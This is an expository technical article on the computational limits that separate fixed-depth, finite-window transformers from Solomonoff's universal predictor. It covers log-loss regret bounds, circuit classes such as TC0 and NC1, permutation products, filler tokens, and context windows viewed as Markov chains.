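# Computational limits separating transformers from universal sequence predictors

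## What a universal predictor is and what a transformer computes

Sequence prediction means assigning a probability to each possible next symbol in a sequence, given the symbols before it. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, does this with a weighted average over every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far. No computer can carry it out exactly. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, computes these probabilities with a fixed number of layers of arithmetic, applied to a limited stretch of preceding text. Both methods output the same kind of prediction, so the same score applies to both.

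### Log loss and mixtures

Log loss, measured in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. The loss is one bit if that probability was 1/2, two bits if it was 1/4, and zero if it was 1.

Suppose the sequence is 01010101. A predictor that assigns probability 1/2 to each bit loses 8 bits. Another predictor starts with 1/2, then assigns probability 0.9 to the opposite of the previous bit. It loses 1 bit on the first symbol and about 0.15 on each of the other seven, roughly 2.1 bits in total. If the eighth bit had broken the pattern, the second predictor would have lost 3.3 bits on that symbol, but its total loss would still have been only 5.2 bits.

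Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so losses add. A predictor's total loss on a string x is therefore −log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability it gives to the whole string. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) calls the difference between two predictors' total losses regret.

The theory of universal prediction rests on a two-line calculation about regret. Take a list of predictors ν₁, ν₂, … and give them positive weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to at most 1. Their Bayesian mixture is

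ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

No term of the sum is negative, so ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x) for each i. Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ νᵢ(x) + log₂(1/wᵢ).

The mixture therefore loses at most log₂(1/wᵢ) bits more than predictor i, however long the sequence is. With nine coins, whose chances of heads are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and a weight of 1/9 on each, the total penalty for not knowing which coin is being tossed is at most 3.2 bits. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) derives this bound without any assumption about where the data come from, so it holds even if an adversary picks the sequence.

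A predictor is universal for a class of sources if its total extra loss against any source in the class never exceeds a constant that depends only on that source. The coin mixture is universal for a class of nine sources. Solomonoff's class contains everything a computer can generate.

### The mixture of all programs

A Turing machine is an idealized computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine, U, takes a description of any other Turing machine as part of its input and imitates it, so it can run any program. For prediction, it is convenient to use a U that writes its output on a one-way tape, where it can't change a bit once written, and that may keep writing forever.

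The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U produce x. A string of a million ones has a very short program, but a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. Hutter (2007) explains in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that switching to another universal machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that is the same for all x, about the length of a compiler from one machine's language to the other's. Sterkenburg cautions that someone who chooses the machines after seeing a particular sequence can make the difference as large as they like. The theory is therefore much more informative about long sequences than short ones.

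Solomonoff's mixture gives a string x the value

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum counts only minimal programs, those with no shorter opening segment that already prints x. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, also describes M(x) as the probability that U prints a string beginning with x when its input is a sequence of fair coin flips. The flips produce a given L-bit program with probability 2^−L, which is its weight in the sum. The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x).

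After a run of alternating bits, "alternate forever" is among the shortest programs still in the sum, and it has much of the weight. "Alternate for 1,048,576 bits, then print zeros" also fits the data but needs a few more bits to specify the stopping point. Hutter (2007) worked out the similar case of a sequence of n ones. The probability that M assigns to a zero coming next is about 2^−K(n), which is tiny for most large n but jumps wherever n has a short description, as 2²⁰ does. The jumps occur because M keeps every program that fits the data, and the bound on total loss keeps their combined effect small.

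Some programs print x and then stop, or compute forever without printing another bit, so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). This makes M a semimeasure, a function in which the probabilities of a string's continuations may add up to less than the probability of the string itself. Rescaling M gives a proper probability when one is needed.

The error bound follows from the coin-flip picture. Let μ be the true source, and suppose that some program computes its probabilities. Write K(μ) for the length of the shortest such program. With a constant number of extra bits it becomes a program that turns coin flips into samples from μ. Now feed random flips to U. With probability of about 2^−K(μ) the opening flips spell out this sampler, and the flips after that supply its randomness, so that the output begins with x with probability μ(x). Hence, for some constant c that depends only on U,

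M(x) ≥ c · 2^−K(μ) · μ(x), and so −log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ) + log₂(1/c).

If the source has a program of 1,000 bits, M loses about 1,000 bits more than a predictor that knew the source from the start, or a thousandth of a bit per symbol over a million symbols. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected squared differences between M's probabilities and the true ones also have a finite sum, so M's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability one. As *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out, learning the right probabilities does not mean foreseeing every outcome, and the guarantee does not automatically extend to transformers or other computable predictors.

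The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Hutter's example is a source that repeatedly shows the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. K(μ) is then about a million, and the bound allows errors on that scale, even though M has almost nothing left to learn after seeing the picture once. A finer bound accounts for this by measuring the complexity of the source relative to the data already seen.

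### Why no computer can run the mixture

A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in rotation. In each round, it starts a few new programs and runs each one already started for one more step. Whenever a program of L bits prints x, the computer adds 2^−L to a running total, which never falls and converges to M(x). But nobody can tell how close the total is, because a short program that has printed nothing so far may still print x. Deciding whether such programs will print x would, in general, require solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. The predictions are even harder to approximate. They are ratios of two such totals, so the estimates can rise or fall on their way to the limit, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no procedure approximates them steadily from one side.

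No computable predictor can be universal for all computable sequences, by an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by computing the predictor's output at each step and then writing down a bit to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor's loss is then at least one bit on every symbol. The sequence is computable because this procedure is a program for it, and a predictor that contained that program would have zero loss.

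A transformer is a computable predictor, so the argument applies to it, but it applies equally to all other software, so we learn little about transformers from it alone. The sequence that defeats a predictor takes slightly more work to compute than the predictor does, so computable predictors can still be universal for sources under a stated time limit. How far a transformer falls short of those predictors depends on how it works.

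### What a transformer computes

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes the decoder-only transformer, the kind that language models use, in fewer than fifty lines of pseudocode. The transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, mostly common words and fragments such as "ing" or "pre".

The network looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a vector of typically several thousand numbers. Information about the token's position enters here or in the attention step that follows. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two steps.

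Attention moves information between positions. From its own vector each position computes a query q, a key k and a value v. To update the current position, the layer compares its query with the key of every position t up to and including its own, and turns the comparisons into weights:

αₜ = exp(q·kₜ/√d) / Σᵤ exp(q·kᵤ/√d),

where d is the length of the query vector. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The position receives the average of the values vₜ, weighted by αₜ. Later positions stay masked, since a predictor must not see the symbol it has to predict. Several such "heads" run side by side, each with its own learned matrices.

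The feed-forward step works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The attention and feed-forward steps each add their output to their input, so a layer modifies what earlier layers computed rather than replacing it.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a normalization turns the scores into probabilities. One run of the input through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one next-token distribution. To generate text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs another forward pass.

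Training adjusts the entries of all these matrices, called the weights, to reduce the log loss on a large body of text. The bound on M limits the same quantity. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* states that M and a transformer share this objective, but that M averages over programs while a transformer learns a finite family of vector transformations, and that no general mathematical equivalence connects them.

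Most of what a designer could vary in a transformer is fixed once the model is deployed. The dense model in the Japanese LLM-jp-4 family has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). Its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can read in one forward pass, is 65,536. Much larger models differ more in the number of weights than in depth. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Chinese model with 61 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers and a window of about a million tokens. It has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion take part in the computation for any one token. Precision is also limited. The Korean model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which also has 61 layers, has a design suited to serving in NVFP4, a number format with four bits per entry. A transformer is a fixed system if its weights, precision and window are fixed, along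 with the rule for which tokens enter the window.

### Three separate gaps

A program in Solomonoff's mixture may run for any length of time before it prints the next bit. LLM-jp-4's dense model has a fixed 32 layers of attention and feed-forward computation. A longer input adds work within each layer, where positions are processed in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. If the next symbol depends on a million steps, each requiring the result of the one before, a forward pass can compute it only if there is a shortcut that fits within the available depth. The theory of shallow circuits makes this limit precise.

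A transformer's memory is limited by its context window. Suppose Hutter's repeating picture consists of a million random bits, and a transformer reads them one per token through a window of 65,536 tokens. Once the picture starts repeating, predicting each bit is trivial to compute, since it equals the bit a million places back. But that bit has left the window, and a plain transformer retains nothing from tokens it can no longer read. It therefore keeps losing about one bit per symbol, whereas M incurs that loss only the first time the picture appears.

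More layers and a longer window would still not determine how the predictor weights different programs. M gives every program some weight and adjusts the weights as data arrives, but a predictor can be able to run any program without doing this. Suppose a predictor R is built around a universal machine. If the input opens with a program between special markers, R runs that program and gives probability 0.99 to each bit it prints. Otherwise, R gives every bit probability 1/2. R is Turing-complete, meaning that it can compute every function that some Turing machine computes, on inputs of any length. Yet if the input is 010101… with no opening program, R loses a million bits over a million symbols, while M loses no more than the length of a short program plus a constant. R could run a program that alternates forever, but it has no mechanism for giving that program more weight when the data supports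 it. Conversely, the nine-coin mixture is universal for its class even though it runs no programs.

The distinction matters for Young and Witbrock's hypothesis, in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024), that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method of prediction. They treat proofs that transformers can emulate arbitrary Turing machines as key support, but those proofs concern running programs, not weighing them. To do the weighing, they suggest a network whose weights are the average of the weights of many emulators. But M averages predictions, and averaging the weights does not in general average the predictions, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Young and Witbrock also acknowledge obstacles: the usual emulations store a tape in the digits of a single number, which requires unlimited precision,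 and the states of many emulated machines would have to share the same neurons.

Ebtekar and colleagues make a parallel point about learning. Suppose an unknown function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, and the data show that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible values at 0. For example, f(x) = x gives 0 there, while a cubic polynomial that also fits gives 9. A learner that can represent all these functions has no reason to choose either one until it weights some above others. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore call it misleading to credit the success of neural networks to theorems showing that these networks can approximate any function, which histograms can also do.

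Training might supply the missing weights. If the training sequences come from randomly drawn programs, then in an idealized limit the predictor with the lowest log loss is Solomonoff's mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) proves that when training gets only close to this optimum, the extra error, averaged over the programs, stays proportional to the shortfall. The error can be much larger in an environment with a small prior probability, because a rare environment hardly affects the average that training minimizes. A low average loss therefore does not establish universality, which requires a guarantee for every source in the class, including the rare ones.

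## What one forward pass can compute

Circuit complexity is the branch of computer science that studies how many gates and successive steps a computation needs. Its results put an upper bound on what a transformer of fixed depth can compute in one forward pass, however it is trained.

### Circuits of fixed depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates with no loops. Each gate reads some bits and outputs one bit. AND, OR and NOT gates have their usual meanings, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other's outputs can run at the same time, so size corresponds to total work and depth to the time a fully parallel machine would take.

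A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. Complexity theorists study how fast the circuits' size and depth grow with n. The table describes three circuit classes, with examples from *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026). All three allow polynomial size, meaning at most n^k gates for some constant k.

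| Class | Gates | Depth | Examples of what it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | NOT, and AND and OR with any number of inputs | constant | adding two n-bit numbers |
| TC0 | the same, plus majority | constant | counting, adding n numbers, multiplication, division, sorting |
| NC1 | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs | proportional to log n | evaluating a Boolean formula |

AC0 is smaller than TC0, because no AC0 family computes majority. TC0 lies inside NC1, because a logarithmic-depth tree of two-input gates can replace a majority gate. Nobody knows whether NC1 contains anything outside TC0.

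A circuit family may use a different design for every input length, so some families can solve problems that no program can. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that some family decides whether the n-th Turing machine halts, given a string of n ones, because the n-th circuit can have the right answer wired in. No program could generate this family. Theorists exclude such cases by requiring that one simple program produce all the circuits.

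Theorems about transformers are also about inputs of growing length. They usually apply to a scaling family, a series of transformers whose context window and numerical precision grow with the input while the number of layers stays the same.

### From transformer to circuit

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can compute only functions in TC0. Logarithmic precision means that, for an input of n tokens, every number in the network has at most c·log₂ n bits, for some constant c. With c = 1, the limit for a million tokens is about 20 bits. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the method, which replaces each part of the network with a small circuit and then connects the circuits.

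Most parts of a forward pass need only a lookup table. A number with c·log₂ n bits has at most n^c possible values, so a circuit can have one AND gate for each value and use OR gates to output the answer. This takes constant depth and polynomially many gates for any function of such a number. Such tables can multiply two numbers, take exponentials, divide, round and apply the nonlinear function of the feed-forward step.

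Long sums are harder, because a table with n numbers as its input would be exponentially large. Attention needs two such sums, one of n exponentials to normalize its weights and one of n weighted values. A circuit can compute each sum with majority gates, using one gate for every possible value k of the sum. Bit j of a number is worth 2^j, so the circuit feeds that bit into each gate 2^j times, which is at most n^c. Suitable constant inputs make gate k output 1 exactly when the sum is at least k. The sum is then the k for which gate k outputs 1 and gate k + 1 outputs 0, and a final table converts it to binary.

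One layer is a short, fixed series of table lookups and sums. The circuit computes all positions in parallel, which multiplies its size by n but leaves its depth unchanged. If a layer takes 50 levels of gates, 32 layers take 1,600, whether the input has ten tokens or ten million. The depth is constant and the size is polynomial, so the forward pass is in TC0.

Rounding complicates the argument. The circuit above computes an exact sum and rounds once at the end, but hardware rounds after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the TC0 bound still holds with rounding at every step if the numbers are fixed-point. The paper leaves open whether the bound holds for floating-point numbers with logarithmic precision.

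With a constant number of bits, the bound falls to AC0. Li and colleagues treat a running sum as a machine whose state is the current total, so constant precision gives it only a constant number of states. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, for example, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so a running count of ones gets stuck there. Rounded addition also preserves order, so adding the same number to two totals never makes the smaller one overtake the larger. If one pass through a string of inputs raises the total, each repetition of the string can only raise it further or leave it unchanged. The total therefore can't alternate between two values, as a count modulo 2 would have to. A classical theorem shows that AC0 circuits can simulate every finite machine that never cycles in this way.

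A transformer with constant precision therefore can't compute the parity of a bit string, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd, in one forward pass. He and colleagues cite a stronger result by Johan Håstad, who showed that AC0 circuits give the right parity of a random string with probability at most 1/2 plus an amount that shrinks almost exponentially with the string's length n. His result doesn't depend on any conjecture. A two-state program predicts the same bit without error.

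Real models fit neither idealization perfectly. Their precision is constant, as the AC0 bound assumes, but at 16 or 32 bits it is also roughly logarithmic for a window of a million tokens.

### The same bound for probabilities

Circuit classes concern definite answers, but log loss depends on probabilities, so prediction requires a result about the logits, which are the scores for the possible next tokens before normalization. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) derives one from a theorem by David Chiang. For any transformer of fixed depth and any polynomial p(n), some function in TC0 approximates the logits to within 2^−p(n) on inputs of length n. Mirtaheri and colleagues also show that text sampled with the approximate logits has almost the same distribution as text sampled from the transformer.

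If each logit shifts by at most ε, the base-2 logarithm of each probability shifts by at most about 2.9ε. With p(n) = n, the TC0 predictor's loss on the prediction after n tokens therefore exceeds the transformer's by at most about 2.9 · 2^−n bits, which adds up to less than 3 bits over an endless sequence. So for every transformer of fixed depth, there is a TC0 predictor with the same total loss up to a constant. If every TC0 predictor has unbounded extra loss on some source, then every such transformer does too.

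### The product of a list of permutations

A permutation rearranges a row of objects. For the row ABCDE, one permutation swaps the first two objects, and another moves the first object to the end. Swapping and then moving gives BACDE and then ACDEB. Moving and then swapping gives BCDEA and then CBDEA, so the order matters. The product of a list of permutations is the single permutation that has the same effect as applying the whole list in order. Suppose the input is a list of n random permutations of the five objects, one per token, and the next token must be their product.

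A short program predicts that token correctly at every length. It stores the current arrangement, updates it with each permutation and prints the result at the end. Five objects have 120 arrangements, so the program needs only 120 states.

A circuit can be faster than this program by multiplying neighboring permutations in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on. Each multiplication is a lookup in a table with 14,400 entries, and a list of a million permutations takes 20 rounds. The circuit's depth is logarithmic in the length of the list, which puts the problem in NC1.

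Constant depth is a different matter, because David Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in NC1 reduces to this one. A constant-depth circuit can rewrite any instance of such a problem as a list of permutations whose product gives the answer. Suppose one list has the product g if x is true, another has the product h if y is true, and the product of each is otherwise the identity, which changes nothing. We can build an AND gate by joining the two lists, followed by versions that produce the inverses g⁻¹ and h⁻¹. If x or y is false, everything cancels and the product is the identity. If both are true, the product is ghg⁻¹h⁻¹, which differs from the identity as long as g and h don't commute. Each gate makes the list about four times as long, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a list of polynomial length. With four objects or fewer, nesting this construction eventually yields only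 the identity, which is why the example needs five.

If a fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision computed the product correctly for inputs of every length, this problem would be in TC0, as would all of NC1. So no such transformer exists unless TC0 equals NC1.

The failure extends to random lists. He and colleagues consider only the 60 permutations that consist of an even number of swaps, since a TC0 circuit can compute whether a product is even or odd by counting. They assume a slightly stronger conjecture, that constant-depth circuits fail at every large length and not just at infinitely many. Under this assumption, a TC0 circuit computes the product of a long random list correctly with probability at most 1/60 plus a term that shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. The proof randomizes an arbitrary list by inserting a random permutation and its inverse between neighbors. If a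 circuit had even a small advantage on random lists, running it on many randomized copies would produce a pattern of answers that reveals the original list's product.

The bound also applies to the average probability that a transformer gives to the correct token. An average probability of 1/60 means an average loss of at least log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. If a source produces ever longer random lists, each followed by its product, a fixed-depth transformer loses an average of at least about 5.9 bits per product in the long run, even if its window and precision keep growing. By contrast, the total extra loss of Solomonoff's mixture never exceeds the length of a short program plus a constant. If the conjecture holds, fixed-depth transformers are not universal even for sources that a small finite machine can imitate.

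### Theorems and conjectures

Transformers are provably contained in TC0, subject to the assumptions about rounding. NC1 is widely conjectured to be larger than TC0, but no proof is in sight. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) note in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* that even for depth two, the best previous lower bounds were a decade old and covered only circuits with fewer than quadratically many gates.

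The recent AI proofs in complexity theory have not settled whether TC0 and NC1 differ. In November 2026 Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, a separation for circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, explains that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional classes such as TC0 and NC1. Trusted conjectures can also turn out to be false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, from which researchers had derived many other hardness results since 1999. The permutation example doesn't depend on that hypothesis, but it does depend on the unproved conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1.

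Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove a limit without relying on an unproven conjecture. Their task is a chain of lookups in L tables. Each result and an extra argument together determine which entry to read in the next table. The input lists the last table first. In a decoder-only transformer, earlier positions can't attend to later ones, so computation at the last table's positions can't use the value that selects one of its entries.

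Let H be the number of attention heads, d the dimension of each head and p the number of bits per number. Chen and colleagues show that L layers can't solve the task if H·d·p is at most n^(2^(−4L)). A very small transformer can solve it with one more layer, or by writing down L intermediate results. The proof treats segments of the input as players who exchange messages, with one round per layer. H·d·p limits the length of the messages, and earlier segments retain nothing from later ones. After each round, a large set of inputs still leads to identical messages, and after L rounds that set contains inputs with different answers.

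The theorem applies only to inputs far longer than existing models handle. For a model with just two layers, H·d = 4,096 and 16-bit precision, H·d·p is 2¹⁶ and the exponent is 1/256, so the input must have at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens. The theorem's importance is theoretical, since earlier unconditional bounds of this kind covered only a single layer. It also depends on the rule that positions can't read ahead. For encoders, which lack this rule, a comparable bound would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

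### Filler tokens

Appending blank tokens, such as a row of dots, to a transformer's input lets it do more computation in one pass. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that with polynomially many blank tokens, fixed-depth transformers solve exactly the problems in TC0. The theorem applies to an idealized form of attention that averages over the best-matching positions.

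Filler tokens can't take a transformer beyond TC0, because the padded input still has polynomial length and the number of layers stays the same. The same circuit simulation works, but with a wider circuit. The filler is known in advance, so it carries no results from one pass to the next.

Merrill and Sabharwal show that padded transformers reach all of TC0 by using an equivalent description of the class in logic. A problem is in TC0 if a formula can express it with variables for positions in the input and phrases such as "for some position" and "for most pairs of positions". For an input of length n, there are n^k ways to assign positions to k variables, and the construction uses one filler token for each. For example, checking whether most pairs of positions hold the same symbol takes 10,000 filler tokens for an input of 100 symbols. The token for positions i and j retrieves the two symbols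 and compares them, and a later layer averages the results to determine whether more than half match. Each level of nesting in the formula requires another layer.

Without filler, attention makes only about n² comparisons per layer, too few for problems that require n³ operations at once. Svete and colleagues show that fixed-depth transformers padded with filler correspond to AC0 at constant precision and to TC0 at growing precision. This holds for both common idealizations of attention and for any width that leaves each position enough bits to store its own number. Filler would therefore help with the permutation example only if TC0 turned out to equal NC1. Going beyond these classes takes more depth, for example from repeating layers in a padded transformer.

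### Tasks that need no written reasoning

He et al. define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that circuits of a given constant depth and polynomial size can reach on it. A transformer that answers in one pass, or in any constant number of passes, can't exceed this ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, written reasoning is unnecessary in principle. The ceiling is 100% for counting, sorting and arithmetic, and He et al. expect the same for everyday jobs such as classifying a message or extracting a fact from it. For products of the 60 even permutations of five objects, the ceiling is no better than guessing if the conjecture is true.

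Experimenters trained small transformers to compute products of permutations. Models that wrote down the running product after each step were right at every length tested, up to 128. When filler replaced the written steps, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained to answer without writing the steps could multiply about 8 permutations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, so each doubling of depth nearly quadrupled the number they could handle.

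A low score without written steps doesn't prove that a task requires them. On another group of 60 elements, whose ceiling is 100%, the small models without written steps reached only 25% on the longest lists. Qwen3 language models with up to 32 billion parameters scored at most 3% on lists of 4 to 16 elements when they had to answer immediately, even for a group in which order doesn't matter. Shallow circuits can solve that problem at any length, so limited depth can't explain the failure. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, four open models lost 52 to 60 percentage points when filler replaced their reasoning, but this doesn't prove that the problems require written steps, because the benchmark's ceiling is unknown.

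Conversely, the asymptotic bounds don't rule out success at any given length, because a large enough lookup table can answer every input of that length. Permutation products don't need a lookup table, because the method of multiplying in pairs also works in a transformer. In the first layer, each position combines its permutation with the one before it. In the second, it combines the result with the result from two positions back, and after k layers it has the product of the last 2^k permutations. LLM-jp-4 and DeepSeek-V4 both have enough layers to do this for any list that fits in their windows. LLM-jp-4 would need 16 of its 32 layers to cover its window of 65,536 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4 would need 20 of its 61 to cover its window of about a million.

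Other computations have no known shortcut like this. One example is squaring a number n times, keeping only the remainder after each squaring when dividing by the product of two large secret primes. Cryptographers conjecture that nobody can get the result in far fewer than n successive steps without knowing the primes, and Li and colleagues classify iterated squaring as inherently serial. If the conjecture is right, a 61-layer model without written intermediate steps would run out of depth long before a list of squarings filled a million-token window.

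## What a finite context window rules out

A finite context window restricts which tokens a transformer can read, whereas limited depth restricts what it can compute from them. The window's limits don't depend on unproved conjectures about circuits.

### A Markov chain with an enormous table

A Markov chain moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. In a chain of order K, the current state is the last K symbols. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model with a window of K tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens is a Markov chain whose states are the possible contents of the window. At each step the model appends a token, and once the window is full it also drops the oldest one.

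With two symbols and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. The chain can move from 011 only to 110 or 111. In general, with V symbols and a window of K tokens, there are V^K full windows, each with V possible successors, so a table of their transition probabilities has V^(K+1) entries. The proof treats the model as a black box, so it applies to any architecture that predicts from the last K tokens alone. It doesn't apply to systems that also carry a recurrent state or store notes outside the window.

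The equivalence implies that two histories with the same last K tokens always lead to the same prediction, and that the prompt's influence on the generated text eventually fades. Zekri and colleagues prove that the chain approaches a single long-run distribution wherever it starts, at a rate that depends on δ, the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. In a toy model with a window of three bits, the chain converged in about 300 steps at the ordinary sampling temperature. At a low temperature, which strongly favors the most likely token, it had not converged after a million steps.

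The guarantee is of no practical use for real models. The probabilities of reaching the V^K possible windows add up to 1, so δ is at most 1/V^K. For GPT-3, which has a window of 2,048 tokens, the bound becomes informative only after more than 10^9,000 tokens.

The equivalence does not imply that the model works like a table of counts. GPT-3's table would have about 10^9,632 entries, but its training data contained about 5 × 10^11 tokens, so counting would leave almost every row empty. GPT-3 fills the whole table using a rule defined by its 175 billion weights. Much shorter rules can also fill large tables. For example, the rule "the next bit matches the bit 50,000 places back with probability 0.99" fills all 2^100,000 rows of the table for a 100,000-bit window.

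Such a rule can also learn from the text in the window. Zekri and colleagues gave the small language model Gemma 2B sequences from unfamiliar Markov chains and compared its predictions with estimates made by counting transitions. The two methods did about equally well on a chain with three states, but Gemma did better on a random walk with 700 states, probably because neighboring states of a random walk behave alike, and counting transitions separately for each state makes no use of that similarity.

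A finite context window drops tokens strictly by age. A laptop also has a finite number of states, but a program running on it can keep one important bit from the start of a sequence for as long as it runs, so we learn little about a predictor from knowing only that it is finite. A model that generates text can preserve a fact by writing it again, but a model that predicts someone else's text can't do this because it doesn't control what enters its window.

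### A block longer than the window

As with Hutter's repeating picture, a transformer's loss stays at about one bit per symbol when a source repeats a random block of bits longer than the window. Suppose the block has 200,000 bits, the window holds 100,000 one-bit tokens, and the transformer's weights contain no information about the block. The bits in the window are always independent of the next bit, so no calculation on them can give the correct next bit a probability above 1/2 on average.

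The transformer therefore loses about 200,000 bits on every copy, or about 2,000,000 bits after ten copies. Its predictions are no better on the third copy than on the second, because it receives the same windows in the same order. The total loss of Solomonoff's mixture M never exceeds about 200,000 bits plus a constant, because a program of that length can store the block and print it repeatedly.

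A window of 199,999 tokens never contains the bit that the predictor needs, whereas one slightly longer than the block would almost close the gap. With 200,030 tokens, the oldest 30 bits match the newest 30, which reveals the repetition, and the bit after the old 30 is the right prediction. But for any fixed window there are longer blocks, so no predictor with a fixed window is universal even for repeating sequences.

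A window can also fail when the relevant information is tiny. In the sequence 1 0 1 00 1 000 1 0000 1 …, each run of zeros is one longer than the last. A short program with a counter predicts every symbol, and the counter needs only 17 bits for runs of about 100,000 zeros. But once the runs are longer than the window, near the end of each run the window contains only zeros. The predictor must then give a 1 the same probability after the last zero as it did one step earlier, when the next symbol was another zero. Whatever that probability is, the predictor loses at least 2 bits on every such run, so its total loss grows without limit while M's stays below a constant.

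### Why a short window often does little damage

These examples are extreme, but *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves a limit on the average loss caused by a finite context window. The limit depends on the mutual information I between past and future. If two predictors both know the source's probabilities but only one has seen the past, I is the average number of extra bits the other loses over the whole future.

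A predictor that uses the source's true distribution but discards its context at the start of each block of ℓ symbols has an expected extra loss of at most I bits per block. A sliding window of ℓ symbols always reaches back at least to the start of the current block, so a predictor with such a window has at least as much context. Its expected extra loss therefore averages at most I/ℓ bits per symbol, and a window of I/ε symbols is enough to keep that average at or below ε.

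This applies to hidden Markov models, a common class of sources. Such a source moves at random among n hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the state. The past affects the future only through the current state, so I is at most log₂ n. For 1,024 states, I is at most 10 bits, so a window of 10/0.1 = 100 symbols is enough for an average error of 0.1 bits.

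The window length needed for prediction doesn't depend on how long the source's memory lasts. In one example from Sharan and colleagues, the source cycles forever through a fixed string of n bits, so its memory of its position lasts indefinitely. A predictor given the string can find that position from a number of recent bits proportional to log n.

The same reasoning explains why the block of 200,000 bits caused so much loss. If the predictor already knew the block, it would need to learn only its current position from the past. The position takes about 18 bits to specify, and a window of a few dozen bits would reveal it. But the block is unknown, so past and future share about 200,000 bits of information. With a window of 100,000 bits, the theorem allows an extra loss of 2 bits per symbol, which is no restriction because a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 loses only 1 bit per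 symbol. A short window is therefore enough when the weights already contain most of what the predictor could learn from the past.

For log loss, the theorem can't be improved by more than a constant factor. Suppose a source prints 90 random bits, repeats the first 10 of them, and then starts over with new random bits. Its past and future never share more than 10 bits of information. When a predictor with a window of 89 bits reaches a repeated bit, the window doesn't contain the original, so the predictor can only guess, even if it is given the exact timing of the repetition. This adds 10 bits of loss for every 100 bits predicted, an average of 0.1 bits per prediction.

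An average error of 0.1 bits per symbol adds up to 100,000 bits over a million symbols, and the total grows without limit as the sequence gets longer. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a short-window predictor is universal. Sharan and colleagues read it partly as a criticism of average error, because a model can score well on that measure while missing every long-range dependency, as long as such dependencies are rare.

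### The cost of learning the right probabilities

The theorem assumes that the predictor knows the right probabilities for every window. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible windows of 100 binary symbols, and about 10^470 possible windows of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Sharan and colleagues prove that counting works for hidden Markov models, but the number of observations their proof requires grows exponentially with the window's length. For an alphabet of d symbols, that number is d raised to a constant times (log n)/ε.

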